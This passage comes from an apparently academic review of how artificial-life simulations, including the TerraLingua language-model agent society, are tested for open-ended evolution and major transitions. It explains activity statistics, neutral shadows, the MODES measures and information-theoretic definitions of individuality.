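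In *TerraLingua*, language-model agents wrote texts that included food maps, plans for sharing energy, assignments of roles, and orders that later texts rejected. Another model, Claude, scored each text for novelty and traced which earlier texts had influenced it. In the main condition, about 1 text in 250 received a medium or high score, and most scored zero. The longest chains of influence averaged 175 steps, but chains stayed short when agents could write texts without seeing existing ones. *TerraLingua* therefore bases its conclusion on the combination of new texts, long chains of influence, and a measure of complexity that rewards varied words and elaborate sentences.

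The experiment shows that texts were reused, but it is weaker evidence of open-endedness. In worlds with abundant food and longer memory, populations lasted a quarter as long as in the main condition, yet their longest chains averaged 102 steps. Long chains may be partly a result of long runs. Runs in the main condition averaged 1,671 of a possible 3,000 steps, so populations often died out too early to show whether novelty would continue.

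A more basic difficulty is that language models have already been trained on text about bulletin boards, manifestos and rules for sharing. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, notes that agents in classic simulations had no comparable background knowledge of the world. The theory of latent solutions suggests testing whether a fresh copy of the model can produce the same convention when asked to solve the same problem alone. If it can, the society may only have prompted the model to reinvent something it could already produce. Conventions that no fresh copy could produce would be much better evidence that the culture had gone beyond its starting point.

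### What the simulations add to the cultural list

Of language and the seven cultural transitions on Turney's list, these models come closest to simulating the domestication of plants. Powers and Lehmann's groups grow through cooperative farming, but the model represents farming as a formula for how much food people can produce and doesn't include crops that evolve alongside them. Turchin and colleagues include horses and weapons only as influences on war. None of these models simulates the origin of language, herding, metalworking, the plough, industry or information technology.

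| Model | Supplied at the start | Evolved | What happened to the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and colleagues | Communities, conquest, break-up, the spread of military technology | The distribution of institutions and large states | Existing societies grew and split |
| Powers and Lehmann, 2013 | Fifty groups, a punishment system, technology that feeds more people | Cooperation and the share spent on punishment | Groups grew from 20 to 200 or 1,000 |
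| Powers and Lehmann, 2014 | Fifty groups, leaders who coordinate better | Acceptance of leaders and the share they take | Groups grew from 20 to about 80 |
| *TerraLingua* | Agents with language, inherited personalities, lasting texts | The contents and lineages of texts | Agents remained the units that reproduce |

In the models of Powers and Lehmann and in *TerraLingua*, individuals could reproduce alone both at the start and at the end. Large groups put anyone living independently at a competitive disadvantage in the 2014 model, but that person could still reproduce. In Turchin and colleagues' model, a community that leaves a state becomes an independent society again.

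Groups do not produce daughter groups in any of these models, with the partial exception of states that break up into smaller societies. These smaller societies can inherit the state's institutions, but break-up is a failure that selection works against, whereas selection favors organisms that leave offspring. Institutions, preferences and texts are passed on, and they can spread without their group copying itself.

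None of the simulations adds a further level of organization. A state that conquers others becomes one larger state, and a patch cannot join another patch. Agents in *TerraLingua* could write a treaty between communities, since they can write almost anything, but in the program only individual agents would still have energy, die and reproduce.

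## Detecting a transition, and what it proves

In *TerraLingua*, as in nearly all the other simulations, the program defines what an agent or a group is, so the researchers knew where to look. A transition that nobody had planned would be harder to spot. Researchers have methods for measuring how open-ended a system's evolution is and for picking out individuals in raw data, but none yet works as a general detector of transitions.

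### Counting what persists

Norman Packard and Mark Bedau devised evolutionary activity statistics in the early 1990s. Their idea was that useless things tend to disappear from an evolving population, so whatever persists is probably useful. A researcher chooses which components to follow, such as genes, whole genomes or species, and records when each one is present. Channon, in *Passing the ALife test*, gives the formulas. Let $\Delta_i(t)$ be 1 if component $i$ exists at time $t$ and 0 if it does not. The component's activity is the total time it has existed so far, or zero if it is currently absent:

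$$a_i(t)=\begin{cases}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\Delta_i(\tau) & \text{if component } i \text{ exists at } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Four figures then describe the whole system:

$$D=\#\{i: a_i>0\},\qquad A_{\mathrm{cum}}=\sum_i a_i,\qquad \bar{A}_{\mathrm{cum}}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{cum}}}{D},\qquad A_{\mathrm{new}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i:\,a_i\in[a_0,a_1]} a_i$$

$D$ is the diversity of components, $A_{\mathrm{cum}}$ is their total activity and $\bar{A}_{\mathrm{cum}}$ is their mean activity. $A_{\mathrm{new}}$ covers components that have only recently lasted longer than luck would explain. The lower limit $a_0$ should be high enough to exclude components that have lasted by luck, and the upper limit $a_1$ low enough to exclude old ones.

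A system counts as unbounded if its total activity grows without limit while new activity stays above zero. Both conditions are necessary. Total activity grows even in a population whose genes never change, because the genes get older. New activity can stay above zero in a population that loses old adaptations as fast as it gains new ones.

A gene can also persist by luck, so each run has a control called the neutral shadow. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, one is born or dies in the shadow, but there the program randomly picks which organism reproduces or dies.

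In 2001 Channon's Geb became the first artificial system to pass this test. Geb is a world of up to 400 organisms controlled by neural networks, and the run he reported included more than 580 million births. He then looked for faults in the test and found two. First, the shadow drifts away from the real population, so after a long run the comparison is no longer fair. Second, if diversity is limited, a single gene that never disappears makes the mean activity grow for ever.

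The remedy is to reset the shadow to match the real run after every snapshot and to use the median instead of the mean. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* describes this as part of a five-step test. At each snapshot, a component in the real run scores 1, or 0 if it is also in the shadow. Suppose a researcher follows three genes over four snapshots.

| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 |
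|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A, real run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gene A, shadow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gene B, real run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene B, shadow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gene C, real run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gene C, shadow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the last snapshot, A has an activity of 4 and C has 2. B is no longer present, so it isn't counted, and the raw total is 6. Subtracting the activity that random selection would have produced leaves 2 for A and 1 for C, a total of 3, or half the raw figure.

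Stout and Spector tried to make the classification fail by applying it to systems that nobody would call lifelike, such as populations that only drift or evolve toward a fixed goal. None was classified as unbounded, which they attributed largely to this subtraction. According to Channon's 2024 article, Geb is the only artificial system to have passed the corrected test without continuing input from people or nature.

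### A partial pass in 2026

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the first three of Channon's steps to the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen wrote. Its agents move about a grid of 50 by 50 cells, eat one another and clone themselves. The central part of the grid keeps producing random agents, most of which die childless, until one of them starts a lasting lineage. De Pinho and Sinapayen defined a gene as one value of one inherited property, for example a speed of 3 or a limit of six offspring per step.

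The simulation was run 20 times for two million steps. The partial pass rests on total activity, which seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four, and had no clear trend in the other eight. With the shadow subtracted, every run failed. New activity was almost always zero, and total and median activity fell below zero.

Only genes in the real population count towards these totals, so a negative total means that the shadow kept those genes more often than the real run did. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that this happens because random selection lets more variety survive. Another reason may be that a speed of 3 is hardly better than a speed of 4, so a gene defined this way could come and go with little effect. They think the simulation might do better if they tested individuals or species instead. They also judged the curves by eye, and eight runs were still unclear.

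The result illustrates that the statistics measure whether things of a chosen type keep proving useful. If two agents in this simulation began to reproduce as one, the record of speeds and lifespans would show nothing unusual. Packard and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entity they specified beforehand. Bedau and others found one way around it in a study of patents, where a learning algorithm identified clusters of related technologies as the data arrived, so nobody had to list the industries in advance.

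### The MODES toolbox

Shadow runs are hard to build for many systems because the programmer has to isolate every act of selection. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, therefore uses a simpler filter. It keeps only the genomes that still have descendants a set number of generations later, and within those genomes only the sites that affect fitness. It then calculates four measures.

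- **Change** is the number of surviving genomes that were not among the survivors at the previous check.
- **Novelty** is the number that have never been among the survivors before.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of useful sites in any one genome.
- **Ecology** is the diversity of the surviving genomes, which is highest when many kinds are about equally common.

Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on two systems they already understood. In populations of bit strings, complexity rose until it equalled the length of the strings, either 20 or 100 bits, and then stopped, as expected. In Avida, complexity kept rising when organisms could earn rewards for logic tasks. Without tasks, it rose and then fell because selection favoured simpler code.

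Some lineages pass the persistence filter by chance. In a population of $N$ organisms without selection, it takes about $2N$ generations on average before everyone descends from a single member, so a population of 1,000 would need a filter of more than 2,000 generations. Selection shortens this time, and Dolson and colleagues found that a filter of $N$ generations was usually adequate. They regard drift as a legitimate part of evolution. Channon does not accept persistence alone as a substitute for the shadow, because the purpose of comparing against the shadow is to separate useful persistence from persistence that is not useful.

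MODES ranks transitions above the other hallmarks of open-ended evolution, because a new individual typically arises from several organisms that are already complex and diverse. Its developers hoped to add a measure of a system's potential for transitions soon, but the published toolbox has none, and its four existing measures could not easily substitute for one. If two lineages merged their genomes, MODES would record one new genome, more useful sites than before, and perhaps a loss of diversity. A lineage that lengthened its genome by mutation and drove out its rivals could produce the same figures.

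López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, object that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida, which seems inconsistent with the tests on bit strings. Their own measure applies to networks of on-off switches and gives a high score to a network that moves between several long-lasting cycles of activity. They acknowledge that, because the set of switches is fixed, the measure cannot by itself detect a change in the system's boundary. It therefore cannot by itself detect a transition, which is such a change.

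### Finding individuals in raw data

A different approach looks for the boundary itself. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, define an individual as a set of processes that carries information about itself from the past into the future. They start from measurements over time, divide them provisionally into a system $S$ and its environment $E$, and calculate two quantities:

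$$A^*=I(S_{n+1};S_n),\qquad nC=I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Autonomy, $A^*$, measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Non-closure, $nC$, measures how much the environment adds to that prediction. The method is to add variables to the system one at a time and track how $A^*$ and $nC$ change.

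In a simple example, two partners, X and Y, each start on or off at random. At every step, each takes the state the other just had. A third unit, Z, is independent of both and never changes state.

| Proposed individual | Autonomy (bits) | Non-closure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0 | 1 |
| X and Y | 2 | 0 |
| X, Y and Z | 3 | 0 |

X alone gives no information about its own future, which depends entirely on Y. Together, X and Y perfectly predict the pair's future. Adding Z, which is unrelated to both, raises autonomy again because autonomy can never fall as the system grows. But adding Z does not reduce non-closure, so both measures are needed to place the boundary around X and Y.

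This is close to what a detector of transitions needs. It would show the boundary moving outwards as two organisms came to depend on each other, and it allows degrees of individuality and individuals inside individuals. Krakauer and colleagues think it could distinguish half-formed individuals, which have low autonomy, from complete ones. But they say replication may not be essential to individuality. A method that ignores reproduction would pick out a long-lived society as readily as an animal, so a researcher would still have to check whether the whole reproduces.

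Krakauer and colleagues present their method as algebra and do not test it on an evolving population. Van der Wijngaart (2024), in *Which Structures Carry Information?*, tested a related idea in a simulator modelled on Avida. He removed every label that identified an organism, a parent or a copy from the record of each run. He then searched the remaining record of causes and effects for structures that are copied, vary and affect what happens next. The search recovered the organisms correctly in every run, including all 706 in one of them. When he gave a newborn organism another organism's program, the time to its first division matched the inserted program in 96.2 per cent of 30,422 trials.

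The world had only 36 cells, and the search relied on his advance assumptions about what would count as a birth or a lifetime. A test he had registered beforehand also failed in two of the 39 runs that had births, which he attributes to his definition of the reference set. He has not yet shown that the method rejects systems without heredity. He mentions transitions only as a future use of the method, and expects one to appear as a change in which structures play which roles. Goldsby's groups and Tierra's soup would make a good first trial for any such detector, which should find the groups that her program walled off but no larger individuals in Tierra.

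In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) argues that the definition by Krakauer and colleagues cannot handle fusion or division because it compares a fixed set of variables from one step to the next, though he calls this reading provisional. Identical organisms pose another problem. They contain the same information, so nothing in their contents shows that there are two of them. Doubrovinski proposes disturbing a region and following the disturbance. If a change to one copy never reaches the other, they are separate individuals, and if changes to each begin to reach both, they have fused.

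Doubrovinski worked this out for a grid in which each square becomes live if an odd number of its four neighbours are live. Any pattern $q$ squares wide splits into four separate individuals within $q$ steps, because the rule of the grid does the copying. The system doesn't evolve, and Doubrovinski says that his genealogies alone cannot show whether a parent built its offspring or the rule did.

### Is the historical list a fair standard?

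Even with better instruments, we would still have to ask whether major transitions are the right thing to look for. One reason for doubt is that the historical list mixes different kinds of events, which critics in biology have also objected to. If no common process produced both the genetic code and ant colonies, we would learn little about one by reproducing the other.

Researchers in artificial life can avoid much of this difficulty by counting only new kinds of individual, as many biologists now do. The list then supplies examples but does not define a transition. Packard and colleagues put changes in meaning, such as those of the tags on web services, in a separate category called semantic evolution. The narrower definition excludes a simulation of the origin of language, although language may have changed evolution as much as any union of cells did. It still covers both fraternal and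 egalitarian transitions, and producing one kind does not show that a system can produce the other.

### Answers that the designer built in

A programmer who wants groups that reproduce can write a rule that copies groups. Goldsby's program has such a rule, and Turney's joins two patterns on command. This is defensible, since every model must start with something, but that doesn't settle how much credit a result deserves.

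An experimenter can remove a rule and see whether the result survives, as Moreno and Ofria did when they replaced resource waves with an even supply. Another control, based on the neutral shadow, is a run in which groups reproduce just as often but the program chooses at random which ones do. This matters because Sayama's control with random scores produced more new kinds of group than the hash function did, so a simple count of new groups would have been misleading. Blind searches like van der Wijngaart's offer a further check, because a group that exists only as a label in the program should disappear when the labels are removed.

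A designer can build in the answer more subtly by defining an enormous space of possible entities and starting the population in a small part of it. Packard and colleagues note that such a system looks open-ended until it has used up the space. Evolutionary systems in which a language model writes the new variants would be the hardest to judge, because the model's training raises the same doubt as in *TerraLingua*. Running the model without selection would be the natural control.

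### What happens after a transition

A system that undergoes a clear transition nobody wrote into its rules might still never undergo another, if Maynard Smith and Szathmáry were right that transitions are contingent. Packard and colleagues describe an alternative view, in which each particular transition depends on chance but an open-ended process is bound to produce some.

Either way, activity statistics apply to any component, so after a transition a researcher could recalculate them with the new wholes as the components and ask whether useful new kinds of whole keep appearing. The fourth of Channon's steps then applies Ackley's requirement of indefinite scalability, which would suit transitions well. A researcher could report, for example, that a system produced two levels in a grid of a given size and no third level in ten times the space, and others could check and extend that claim.

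### Open-ended evolution on a single level

The test that Geb passed does not require a new level of organisation. The bacteria in Richard Lenski's long-term laboratory experiment are still single cells after more than 60,000 generations, yet Dolson and colleagues treat the experiment as an example of open-ended evolution, and report that the bacteria's fitness is still rising along a curve with no upper limit. Channon and colleagues report that *Genelife*, a version of the Game of Life in which every live cell carries a genome, also kept producing new activity in several configurations. According to Packard and colleagues, some search algorithms generate novelty indefinitely without any evident pressure to adapt.

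An unplanned transition is strong evidence that a system can produce something fundamentally new, but a system without transitions may still be open-ended.

Channon still thinks that transitions, or evolution that improves the capacity to evolve, are promising ways to make complexity grow faster. In Geb, the complexity of the most complex organism grew only with the logarithm of the system's size. If that trend held, no organism in a population of 6.4 quadrillion would have more than about 53 active genes, whereas a nematode worm has about 20,000. He also considers ongoing adaptive novelty necessary for ongoing transitions. If he is right, the easy first step of his procedure could spare researchers a long search for transitions in systems that have already stalled.

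### Kinds of novelty

Disagreement over whether novelty on one level is enough has led researchers to try to classify novelty. In Channon's summary, Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues classify it by its effect on an observer's description of the system. Variation fits the existing model, innovation changes the model, and emergence changes the concepts used to build the model. Tim Taylor built on this scheme in 2019, describing the kinds of novelty in terms of evolution exploring, expanding or transforming a space of possible behaviours.

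| Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Exploratory | A flipped bit in a genome |
| Innovation | Expansive | A new species in an ecosystem |
| Emergence | Transformational | Solitary individuals that become a colony |

A programmer would get different advice from the two schemes. Banzhaf's classification depends on how a system is described. In DISHTINY every cell carries group labels, so the concept of a group is present from the start and the first group of cells counts only as an innovation. In a program that mentions only cells, the same event would count as emergence. The scheme is therefore a good guide to what the designer supplied, but a poor one for comparing systems whose designers described them differently. Taylor's scheme focuses on what would let evolution reach a new region of behaviour, and he found that his formal analysis helped directly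 only with exploration.

Emergence is also broader than a major transition. Banzhaf's examples include species that form an organised ecosystem, which has no offspring. Channon reports examples of variation, innovation and emergence in both Geb and Stringmol, an artificial chemistry of self-copying strings. Stepney and Hickinbotham, who study Stringmol, recommend starting with general measures such as activity statistics and then designing measures for whatever the system has produced. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), which concerns a smooth version of the Game of Life, uses Banzhaf's scheme to define open-endedness but aims to promote only variation and innovation.

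### When open-endedness itself evolves

Howard Pattee and Hiroki Sayama question an assumption behind all these tests, that open-endedness is a fixed property which a system has or lacks from the beginning. They propose that evolution can produce it. López-Díaz and colleagues, who favour this view, give language as an example of a mechanism that organisms created and that made later evolution more open-ended. Borg and colleagues describe a similar change in human culture, which they think was bounded until people learned to copy know-how.

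If open-endedness evolves, a long run with no transition may be a poor guide to what the system will do later, and a transition may be more a cause of open-ended evolution than a sign of it. To test whether it is a cause, a researcher could take a population in which a transition has occurred, break some of its wholes into their parts, and run the wholes and the parts as separate populations under the same conditions. If the parts can no longer reproduce alone, the researcher would have to use their ancestors from before the transition instead. If the transition is a cause, the population of wholes should keep producing useful new kinds of organism for longer than the other population.
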